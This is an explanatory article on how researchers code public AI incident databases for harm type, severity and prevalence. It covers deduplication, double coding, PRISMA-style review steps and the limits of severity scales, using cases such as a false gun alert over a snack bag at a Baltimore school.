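# Coding AI incidents for harm severity and prevalence: what agreement between coders can and cannot show

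## What is an AI incident record, and what does it mean to code one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm, such as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a facial recognition match leads police to the wrong man, or a lawyer files a brief with invented citations. Several public databases collect news articles, court filings and other documents about such events. Researchers then code each entry, which means assigning it to categories by written rules. They code the type of harm, its apparent cause and sometimes its severity, meaning how serious the harm was in that incident. They hope to learn which AI harms are worst and which are most common.

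AI incident records are modeled on those in aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credited shared records of air accidents with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, and proposed keeping similar records for AI. But aviation entries rest on expert investigations, whereas AI entries usually rest on press coverage. Analysts also know how many miles passengers flew, while for most AI systems nobody outside the company knows how often people use them.

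### The three main databases

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites a 2024 CSET count that found five AI incident databases. Two are narrower, one covering software vulnerabilities and the other litigation. Research on AI incidents in general usually draws on the other three.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profits, and opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation set up for the purpose, now runs it. Anyone can submit a document, and editors decide whether it belongs to a new incident, an existing one or neither. The collection held just over 300 incidents in late 2022. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962, with 4,743 attached reports. In September 2026 the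 newest incident on the database's front page was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. The true totals may be somewhat lower, because editors retire some serial numbers when they merge duplicates. By July 2026 the contributor list on the database's *About* page credited the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. The next entry, for anonymous submitters, stood at 156.

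The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest project. It began as a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, and it includes controversies as well as incidents. CSET described the incident databases of 2024 as dependent on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, instead uses language models to select and code news events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure as of September 2025. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and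 a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then repeat this process on the individual articles, and the event receives the most common label among them. Another model writes the title, summary and harm codes from three of the articles, and determines whether the event is already in the monitor. The published procedure includes no step where a person checks an entry.

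The OECD defines an "incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards combined. The hazards for the previous day included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices, a stress test by the rating agency Fitch, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The AIID's editors would normally exclude all three from their list of incidents.

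So the totals are not comparable, and an entry is not always a separate event. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

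When a study pools these sources, the share from each one matters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm to children, assembled 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. About 86% of the incidents therefore came through one automated news feed, the OECD monitor.

### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

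The AIID has the most explicit rules of the three about what an entry is. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) separates the *report*, a single source document, from the *incident record*, the editors' own short account of one event. One record can have many reports. By 2020, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes already had 18 reports under a single incident number. Editors normally add a later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event to the existing record.

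An event qualifies as an AI incident only if it is specific and passes a but-for test, which excludes harm that would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. A company that leaks staff data through ordinary weak access controls has not had an AI incident, even if it collected the data to train a model. The system need not be the main cause of the harm. Editors must judge what would have happened without the system, which is sometimes hard. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. If human guards would impose the same burdens without the cameras, the case may fail the test, however serious the burdens are.

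The AIID had received at least nine reports about those checkpoints but had no known misidentification to link them to. Such cases led McGregor and colleagues to propose the *issue*, an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. For example, a laboratory demonstration that a model is vulnerable to attack is an issue, while an attack that uses the weakness against a real victim is an incident.

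*Near harm* counts as an incident too, but only if something outside the system prevented the injury. If a robot swings dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the AIID's editors record a near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and stops, they usually don't record one, because the safeguard worked as designed.

A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors use this category because some systems repeat an error thousands of times, too often to write up every instance. They may still open a full record when merging events would hide a distinct place or set of actors. The number of incidents in the database therefore depends partly on where editors decide one event stops and the next begins.

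None of these records is a finding of fact. Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a collection of publicly documented allegations, and they tell editors to write "reportedly" or "allegedly" unless a court or regulator has made a finding or the company has admitted the event. The OECD does not verify the articles it collects. The companies involved fill in little of the missing detail. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, the AIID has tried to gather official responses from developers and deployers but has received very few. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, treats uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and severity as unavoidable, and anyone coding the records has to work with that uncertainty.

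### From news article to coded row

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old sat with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert software that scans camera footage for guns raised an alert over his bag of Doritos. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

The AIID's editors attached three articles, from CBS News, the Guardian and the television station ABC7, and wrote a record headed "Alleged False Positive". They named Omnilert as developer, the county's public schools as deployer, and the student and several wider groups as harmed parties. A program then coded the incident by assigning it to categories in an MIT taxonomy of AI risks. The categories appear on the page for the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*.

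The OECD monitor picked up the same evening through more than thirty articles, and a language model coded it in OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025). Jiao and colleagues, working from the AIAAIC entry, coded it by hand as one of their worked examples. The results look like this:

| | Harm | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (language model) | Psychological; human or fundamental rights | No separate code; the explanatory text blames a malfunction |
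| AI Incident Database (program, MIT taxonomy) | No separate code | Lack of capability or robustness; caused by AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| Jiao and colleagues (researchers) | To the student: loss of rights and freedoms. To society: erosion of due process | General robustness and reliability failure |

All three rows are defensible, but they would produce different totals. Jiao and colleagues allow one individual harm per incident and chose the loss of liberty, so the student's distress is not in their count of psychological harms. The OECD's model could list several harms, and its record includes the distress. Such differences come from the *codebook*, the written definitions and decision rules that coders apply, and can arise even when no coder makes a mistake.

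### Reliability, validity and selection

Suppose two people code the Kenwood record with the same codebook, without seeing each other's answers. *Reliability* is the extent to which they choose the same categories. Researchers measure it with agreement statistics, and a high value means that the rules are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way.

*Validity* is whether the code matches what happened. For the Kenwood incident, Jiao and colleagues list the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response as a contributing failure. But the school's security department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, according to the principal's account in TheHub.news' *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student*. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's resource officer, who called the police. One of the three articles in the AIID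 record, ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), also reports that safety officials quickly determined there was no weapon.

The wording is defensible, because nobody had to confirm the threat before police came, but it gives the wrong picture of that evening. A person did check the alert, and the result failed to reach the right colleague. The main code is also open to question. Jiao and colleagues' rule is to code the mechanism closest to the harm. On the principal's account, that was the missed cancellation, which points to poor oversight at least as much as to poor image recognition. The principal is an interested party, and the account may be incomplete. Still, two careful coders who had read only a short article about the false alarm would have agreed on "robustness failure", and their agreement would give us no information about the cancelled alert.

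More articles do not necessarily fix this. The OECD's collection includes one headlined "Official: Human error, not AI gun detection system, led to incident". The model's note on that article mentions the human error but still assigns the pivotal role to the AI system. That is a reasonable basis for calling this an AI incident, which is the question the model had to answer, since nobody would have called the police without the alert, but it does not establish which failure mattered most.

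*Selection* concerns the events that never become records. The Kenwood incident reached every database because officers handcuffed a teenager over a snack and newspapers on several continents printed the story. If the principal had noticed the cancellation, the same software error would probably not have led to any news articles. A few weeks later, a second Omnilert alarm led staff at nearby Parkville High School to move students to a safe area. The AI Incident Database has a separate record for that alarm, with a single report.

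MIT states in a notice attached to its machine-coded AIID data that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, that some classifications will still be wrong, and that voluntary reporting biases the sample. A better classifier would reduce the misclassifications but not the sampling bias.

### Why a share of records is not a prevalence

*Prevalence* is how common a harm is in a defined population, for instance the number of false gun alerts per thousand school days under camera surveillance. It needs a denominator, the *exposure*: the people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Incident databases have no such denominator. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

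records = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

A hypothetical database holds twenty records, ten for each of two harms. The first harm occurred 1,000 times in a million uses of a system, and journalists reported one case in a hundred. The second occurred 20 times in 10,000 uses, and journalists reported half the cases. The first harm therefore happened fifty times as often, but the second was twice as likely on any given use. Coders could not learn either fact from the twenty records, however well they coded them.

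Published work easily switches between these meanings. In their abstract, Jiao and colleagues refer precisely to the harms "most prevalent in public reporting". But their research question is about the prevalence of harms to children "observed in practice", which cannot be determined from a tally of 1,331 news-driven records.

Trends in incident counts have the same weakness. Writing in TIME in January, Booth (2026) cited a 50% yearly rise in reported AI incidents as a sign that the technology's potential for harm had become clearer. The OECD notes on the front page of its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be correct, because AI news can grow faster than reported incidents. But the amount of AI news depends on what editors choose to cover. People could be using AI far more, or being hurt by it far less often per use, without either figure showing it.

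## Which steps of a systematic review carry over to incident databases?

In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a question by rules they wrote down beforehand. This makes it harder to pick only the studies that suit a conclusion and lets other people repeat the work. The standard guide to reporting such reviews is PRISMA, a 27-item checklist that Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) revised in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*. They wrote it mainly for studies of health treatments but consider many items suitable for reviews of causes or prevalence. The checklist covers only what reviewers should report, and Page and colleagues warn against using it to judge how well a review was conducted. A statement that an incident study "followed PRISMA" is therefore no evidence that its codes are sound.

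PRISMA distinguishes a *study*, such as a clinical trial, from a *report*, which is any document about it, and a *record*, which is the document's title or abstract as listed in an index. A trial with five published papers is still one study. Incident data have a similar structure, with an event in place of the trial and news articles in place of the papers. But an incident record differs from a PRISMA record because an editor or a model wrote it after somebody had searched for articles, selected some and grouped them. Researchers who start from an incident database therefore rely on other people having done part of the review for other purposes.

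### Protocol and search

The first step of a treatment review, writing a protocol, carries over almost unchanged. The protocol sets out the question, the studies that qualify and the outcomes that count, and reviewers can file a dated copy in a public register so that readers can compare it with the finished paper. This step may matter more for incidents, because people who study AI harms often know the famous cases already and can guess how a given category would apply to them. An incident protocol also needs some items that a medical one lacks: which copy of which database the team will use, what counts as one event, and what coders do when the articles leave out an important fact. To frame the question, Mengesha and colleagues adapted a medical template that names the patients, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome.

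The search step carries over badly. Page and colleagues ask authors to report the full search strategy for every database so that others can repeat it. Nobody can do that for the articles in the AIID. The AIID's correspondence with contributors, described by Mengesha and colleagues, indicates that most submit articles they happened to read, and only some use keyword alerts or searches. The OECD monitor's feed is more regular, but researchers do not control which outlets it covers. A researcher's own query only filters what these databases already hold. Researchers can still report the query, the databases and the dates of access, and state that the original search cannot be repeated.

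### From entries to events

Software can find most duplicate listings of a medical paper, because the title and authors match. Two incident entries about one event may have different headlines, dates and details, so somebody has to judge whether they describe the same event.

The OECD monitor produces many such pairs. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it processes articles in a rolling four-day window, and articles about one event that appear further apart can become separate entries. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian on 1 March. Newspapers cover the accident over the next two days, the city suspends the robots on 12 March, and the pedestrian sues in September. The AIID's editors would attach all these articles to one incident record, but in the monitor they could become three incidents.

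Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in the monitor than in the AIID, even though the monitor checks for existing events. Their clean-up reduced the matches on chatbots and self-harm from eight to one case for 2024, and from 77 to three cases for 2025. Raw matches had therefore risen almost tenfold, while individual cases had risen from one to three. The numbers are too small to reveal much about the trend, but they show that duplicates do not necessarily cancel out in comparisons between years.

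Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They left the OECD monitor out, because it is automatically curated and defines incidents more broadly, and filtered the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository by hand. That left them with 499 incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) kept the monitor in *Whose Risks Count?*, a comparison of AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). To turn the entries of three databases into a list of events, they used a procedure with six steps:

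1. *Pool.* They join entries that share an AIID number or the web address of an article.
2. *Screen.* A language model reads the summary of each OECD event that no AIID or AIAAIC record covers. It keeps the event only if harm occurred and an AI system was part of how it came about.
3. *Cluster.* A program puts entries into the same candidate cluster if their dates lie within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries are similar.
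4. *Split.* The model receives the titles, dates and summaries in each cluster and divides them into groups, one per incident. It may not merge two records from the AIID or AIAAIC at this point, because human editors made those.
5. *Check pairs.* The model compares similar pairs of human-edited records, as well as groups from different clusters that may belong together. Whenever it judges a pair to be the same incident, it repeats the comparison twice without seeing the first answer, and the majority decides.
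6. *Name.* The incident takes the number of its human-edited record or, if it has none, of its earliest entry.

The similarity measure in the third step depends on shared words. Each word in a text receives a weight, usually calculated as

weight = occurrences in the text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

so that "Omnilert" counts for much more than "system". The program then compares the two lists of weights and obtains a score between 0, for no words in common, and 1, for the same words in the same proportions. Allmendinger and colleagues require only 0.2 for a cluster. At such a low threshold many unrelated entries end up together, and the model has to separate them in the next step. For pairs of human-edited records the threshold is 0.3.

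The procedure produced 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. The other 6,129, about 68%, came from the OECD monitor and matched no record in the other two.

The total is more likely to be too high than too low. The model is instructed to keep entries separate when a match is uncertain, because a wrong merge erases an incident, whereas a missed merge leaves a duplicate. The repeat runs also cover only pairs the model has marked as the same, so they can undo a merge but cannot find a missed one. This is sensible for a study that asks whether a company had disclosed the risk behind each incident, but less suitable for counting incidents. In the delivery robot example, the suspension on 12 March falls within 45 days of the accident, but the lawsuit in September does not, and only a shared link or the later check of pairs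 could match it to the accident. Leftover duplicates will probably be most common among cases with long legal aftermaths, which would give those harms extra weight in any tally.

Deciding which entries belong together is a form of coding. Two people can group the same sample of entries independently, so a study that reports agreement on harm types could also report agreement on grouping.

### What counts as one incident

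Removing duplicates requires deciding what counts as one event, which is not obvious for some harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families fell into severe financial difficulty, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The AIID records all of this as Incident 101, but one could equally count each family as an incident, which would give thousands. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes this choice and adds that the start and end dates are unclear. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithmic components entered the process, and the harm to children in foster care continued after the accusations stopped.

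In a tally of incident records, the scandal counts the same as the false gun alert at Kenwood High School. Other records combine several events because their sources do. For example, one AIID record covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms behind each AIID record that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. The estimate was one each for the two matching records from 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 in total for the twelve from 2025. Almost all of that range came from two records, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm.

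Conversely, one event can appear in two records. Since October 2026, the AIID's guide has explicitly allowed editors to keep separate records for a whole disinformation campaign and a single episode within it, if that episode has its own date, victim or consequence. The same article may support both records. Atherton and McGregor have good reason to allow this, since a reader may want to find either one. But anyone who adds up the records counts the episode twice, unless they look for the links that editors are supposed to place between related incidents.

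The right unit to count depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know in how many ways a system can fail needs one entry per system and cause. A regulator who wants to know how many people were hurt needs a count of people, which the articles often don't give. The protocol should therefore name the unit, and the analysis should repeat the main count with another one. PRISMA has an item for such *sensitivity analyses*, and Allmendinger and colleagues carried one out on how to date incidents. They had a date for the start of the harm in 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents in their final comparison, and used the database's own date for the other 865. Their main results held under either way of dating.

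### Screening by two people

Reviewers next decide which candidates qualify. Most organisations that set standards for reviews recommend that two people do this independently, and a randomised trial supports the advice. For *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies*, Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) recruited 280 participants on an online platform, trained them, and randomly assigned each 100 abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. The participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. Two published reviews supplied the correct answers.

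A single screener kept 86.6% of the relevant studies, while a pair kept 97.5%. Pairs also kept more irrelevant abstracts, correctly rejecting 68.7% of them, compared with 79.2% for a single screener. In a set of 1,000 abstracts of which 50 are relevant, one screener would on average miss about seven relevant ones and keep 198 irrelevant ones. A pair would miss about one and keep 297, which leaves more to read at the next stage.

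People who screen studies alone vary widely in how many they miss. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed four earlier evaluations. Across 23 single screenings, the median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. It is less clear whether missing these studies changes a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one study that found no change and another that found substantial changes in three of six screenings. Single screening saves about 60% of the screening time, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*.

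These percentages come from medical abstracts and should not be applied to news stories. Using two screeners does carry over, because the second person can catch a record that the first one missed, but neither can recover an event that the database's editors or models rejected earlier. A language model did the first screening for the OECD monitor, and Allmendinger and colleagues had a second model rescreen the monitor's entries because many describe no harm that has occurred.

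A second reviewer is also more useful for some criteria than for others. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* found that one reviewer may be enough when an abstract fails several criteria or an objective one. With single review limited to those cases, the method still caught between 98 and 100% of eligible studies. An incident study could similarly let one person exclude records that fall outside its period or country. A second opinion is worth the extra work when deciding whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because that is a matter of judgement.

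### Extracting facts and appraising sources

In a medical review, data extraction mostly means copying figures, such as patient numbers or effect sizes, into a table. News articles about AI often leave out the corresponding facts, so coders need a rule for gaps. The two studies used opposite rules. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case they could imagine. In one record, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down. The coders treated the decision as wrong and the user as significantly harmed, although the articles did not establish either. The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues excludes harms that a source reports only as fears. Coders must support each label with an exact quote from the record or its articles, and choose "unknown" if they find none.

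Both rules are clear enough for coders to agree, but the two rules would give different totals from the same records, and the worst-case rule would make AI harms look more severe. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, a set of codes for the causes of AIID incidents, offers a compromise. Its annotators save the relevant text and their reasons, and mark each cause as known or potential, so analysts can count with or without the potential ones.

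Some gaps come from the database rather than the press. The AIID's editors now name the AI system involved in every new incident if the evidence allows, but they don't have to fill in that field when they revise an old record for another reason. In a table of systems by year, this change in editing practice could look like a change in the technology.

Appraisal needs the most adapting. Reviewers of treatments assess the risk of bias in each study, for instance by checking whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. A newspaper story has no study design, but coders can appraise the sources. Atherton and McGregor list what to look for: independence, closeness to the event, openness about where the information came from, specific facts, and a stable and accessible copy.

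It makes sense to assess the evidence for each claim rather than for each article. A company's statement is good evidence of how the company responded but weaker evidence of who was at fault. A court filing proves the date of the lawsuit but not the allegations in it. The number of articles doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, because many outlets rewrite the same original story. For the AI system's role and for the harm, a coder could separately record whether the best support is an official finding, an admission, independent reporting or one party's allegation. Readers could then see whether the most severe incidents are also the worst documented. PRISMA also has items on missing results, but missing incidents are a separate problem that needs other methods.

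### Synthesis and the flow diagram

Many medical reviews end with a *meta-analysis*, which combines the effects measured in different studies and accounts for how precise each estimate is. Incident records contain no such estimates, so reviewers can only count codes, cross-tabulate them and describe cases. PRISMA allows for reviews without a statistical synthesis, but the resulting percentages describe a collection of records, not the effect of a technology.

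The PRISMA flow diagram carries over well. It shows how many items entered a review, how many were removed at each stage, and why. *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram*, the template from Page and colleagues, suggests reporting the number of items from each database where feasible, and separating the items that people excluded from those that automated tools excluded. This separation is especially useful for incident studies, where models do much of the screening. The table shows the figures from the review by Waffenschmidt and colleagues alongside those from Allmendinger and colleagues.

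| Stage | Waffenschmidt and colleagues | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 2,168 search results | Entries in three incident databases |
| After screening of OECD entries and removal of duplicates | 1,064 search results (duplicates only) | 9,001 incidents |
| After the first exclusions | 22 papers to read in full | 2,230 incidents that involve a company registered with the SEC |
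| Later exclusions, with reasons | 18: no relevant evaluation (3), inexperienced screeners (4), no usable figures (11) | 329: company had made no annual filing yet (144), no earlier annual filing with risk factors in the data (133), no later filing (52) |
| Included | 4 evaluations | 1,901 incidents |

As the right-hand column shows, the abstract's finding that companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for half the incidents rests on 1,901 of the 9,001 events, about a fifth. The selection also cut the share of malicious use from 43% of all the incidents to 8% of those in the final comparison, largely because many such records name no company. Without the diagram, a reader who saw only the percentages for the final group could easily take deepfake scams for a minor part of the databases.

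For incidents, the diagram needs an extra box to separate entries that the team rejected because they describe no incident from entries that it merged because they describe the same one. Unlike a rejection, a merge keeps the event in the data and removes only a duplicate account of it.

### How double coding should run

Under PRISMA, authors state how many people collected data from each report and whether they worked independently. For incident records, the work should begin with a pilot in which two coders apply a draft codebook to a small random set of records. They then compare their answers to find rules that two sensible people read differently. Li and colleagues used a random 10% of their incidents for this kind of training. At Kenwood, one coder might choose the software's false alarm as the cause, while the other might choose the principal missing the cancellation. The coders would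 then add a rule for chains of failures, with this case as an example, give the codebook a new version number and try it on fresh records.

Several rounds of revision may be necessary, and they will not remove every difference between coders. CSET's taxonomy of AI harms, which annotators had applied to 214 AIID incidents by 2024, went through repeated revisions of its definitions and examples. According to *Lessons for Editors*, these revisions reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the records.

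In the main round, both coders work alone and from the same saved text. If they read live pages several weeks apart, an editor may have changed the description in between, and they could disagree only because they read different text. It is also best to hide the database's own categories, because a coder who has seen "lack of capability or robustness" on the page is likely to find it plausible. Allmendinger and colleagues, whose coders are language models, leave these fields visible but instruct the models to check them rather than copy them.

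The team next calculates agreement for each variable, before the coders discuss their differences. Once they have settled those differences, agreement would always be perfect. The team leaves out the pilot records because the coders have already settled their differences on them. Li and colleagues coded independently, met from time to time and reached consensus on every disagreement, but their description of the procedure gives no figure for agreement before consensus. A later section covers how to calculate agreement and on how many records.

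Regular meetings improve the codes but make the agreement statistic harder to interpret. After each meeting, the two coders share more unwritten understandings, which partly account for their agreement on later batches. A new coder with only the codebook might agree with them much less often. Teams can report agreement for each batch, write every decision into the codebook, and ask someone who attended none of the meetings to code a sample.

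Disagreements then go to *adjudication*. The coders can discuss them until they agree on a label, or a third person can decide. A third person is preferable when one coder is senior to the other, since the junior coder may give way. "Cannot be determined from the sources" must be a permitted outcome. The adjudicator should also check some records the coders agreed on, because an error they both made will otherwise go unnoticed.

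Finally, the team publishes both coders' original labels along with the consensus label, the supporting passages and the codebook version. Other researchers can then calculate a different agreement statistic, see which categories the coders confused, or test whether a result would change if every disputed record were given the other label. They can't do any of this with consensus labels alone, which don't show where the coders disagreed.

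### A fixed plan for a changing database

One can object that such a plan suits a finished literature and not a database that changes every week. The AIID's editors describe their classification work as open-ended. New systems cause harms that no one foresaw when writing the codebook. Li and colleagues started from published taxonomies but had to add a missing type of harm and several failures that arise from how people use a system. With a fixed codebook, coders would have had to put those cases in the wrong category or under "other".

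Old records also change. Editors merge duplicates, correct labels and revise dates. They may also remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged. Atherton and McGregor point out that merging two names for the same company changes the counts even though no new event has occurred.

The usual way to handle a changing database is to work from a dated copy and log every change to the plan. PRISMA already has an item for protocol amendments and covers reviews that researchers update continually. Its flow diagram for updated reviews has separate boxes for newly included studies. The AIID publishes downloadable snapshots. The OECD monitor has no bulk download, but its website exports up to 100 results at a time, and Mengesha and colleagues assembled a copy from such batches.

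This answers most of the objection. A protocol can change as long as a dated log shows which decisions the researchers made before they saw the results and which they made afterwards. The constant editing is a reason to save copies, since nobody can check a count against pages that have changed.

The latest months in any snapshot of a database will seem to have had fewer incidents than they did, because articles and submissions about an event may arrive months later. A snapshot also preserves mistakes that editors have since corrected, and the team should check before publication whether any of its incidents have disappeared from the live site. Adding a category takes the most work. A team that adds one in June has to recode the earlier records under the new rule or start a new series, because otherwise the harm will seem to have begun in June.

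## How is the severity of a harm put on a scale?

Before coders can rate how serious a harm was, they have to decide whether there was one and whether an AI system was behind it. CSET's harm framework deals with these decisions, and the severity scale that MIT applies to the AIID took its original categories from CSET's work. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements for an AI harm:

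1. an *entity* that experienced it, which can be a person, a group, a company, a place or the natural environment;
2. a *harm event*, meaning that harm definitely occurred, or a *harm issue*, meaning that it did not but reasonably could have;
3. a *direct link* to the system's behaviour, which works much like the AIID's but-for test;
4. an *AI system*, which everyone who uses the framework must define for themselves.

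In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The train's AI had nothing to do with the crash, so the direct link between AI and harm is missing. A popular formula for kidney function underestimated the risk to Black patients for decades, but CSET does not count a fixed equation as AI. Many entries in the AI Incident Database also don't meet CSET's definition. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that 59 of the 82 annotated incidents in information and communication meet it.

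The framework also divides harm into *tangible* and *intangible*. An outsider can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or a lost salary. Nobody can directly observe an intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological distress, although it may have visible effects. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, so there is good reason to code it separately. But the division reflects how easily people can verify a harm, not how serious it is. A study that kept only tangible harms would be more reliable, but it would count a scraped knee and leave out some of the gravest cases, such as violations of civil rights.

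Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference between harm that occurred and harm that might occur with a self-driving car that misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car injures a pedestrian, coders record a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, they record a near miss. If the junction is empty, they record a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt someone later. CSET's coders make these distinctions only for tangible harm, since news reports rarely contain enough detail to make them for intangible harm.

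### Severity in CSET's two taxonomies

CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, gave each incident one overall grade. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page has the definitions and the results for 100 incidents:

| Level | Definition, shortened | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
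| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on money, property or liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
| Critical | Many deaths, or serious national or global disruption | At most 1 |
| Unclear | | 16 |

Every level from "minor" upwards includes harm that nearly occurred as well as harm that did. An incident where a car kills a pedestrian and one where a car just misses a pedestrian can therefore both be rated "severe". A separate field records whether the harm actually occurred, but it is "unclear" for 44 of the 100 incidents, so analysts often cannot separate actual harm from near misses.

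Eight incidents involved a death, but the coders put at most seven of them at the two severity levels that mention deaths. They must have put at least one fatal incident at a lower level or under "unclear", perhaps because they doubted that the system was responsible.

The second taxonomy has no overall severity grade among its published fields. Its "tangible harm level" records how close the harm came to happening, as in the red light example. It measures seriousness only by counts of deaths and injuries. Under the instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, coders count every reported injury, whether a person lost a limb or scraped an elbow. Coders will agree more easily on such a count than on a grade, but it shows much less about how badly people were hurt. Hoffmann and Frase left severity, and the number of people affected, to future versions.

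### The MIT scale

The tool described in Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, supplies the missing grades by having a language model rate each AIID incident from 1 to 5 in ten categories of harm. In one request, the model summarises the reports and lists the harms. In a separate request, it rates the harms from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings.

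MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, published the criteria in a version that it gave to experts for a survey on future AI risks. Here are five of the ten categories, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Human and civil rights | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to limited restrictions | None to noticeable bias |
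| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
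| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Complete abolition of rights | Systemic oppression worldwide |

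Property damage uses the same bands as financial loss. The criteria for infrastructure, the environment, harmful content and democratic norms are mostly verbal.

The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion. The levels for physical harm are very uneven. Level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are on the same level as a disaster a thousand times as deadly. The level names can also mislead. Losing both legs counts as "minor" physical harm because nobody died.

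People who use the ratings can easily assume that a level means the same in every category, though Mylius does not claim this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, lets visitors sort incidents by their highest score in any category. MIT FutureTech likewise told its experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm. Both procedures treat a 3 for content as equal to a 3 for deaths. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces some of MIT's ratings. One incident that affected children in 2015 has a 3 for malicious content, whereas a 3 for physical harm would mean that somebody died.

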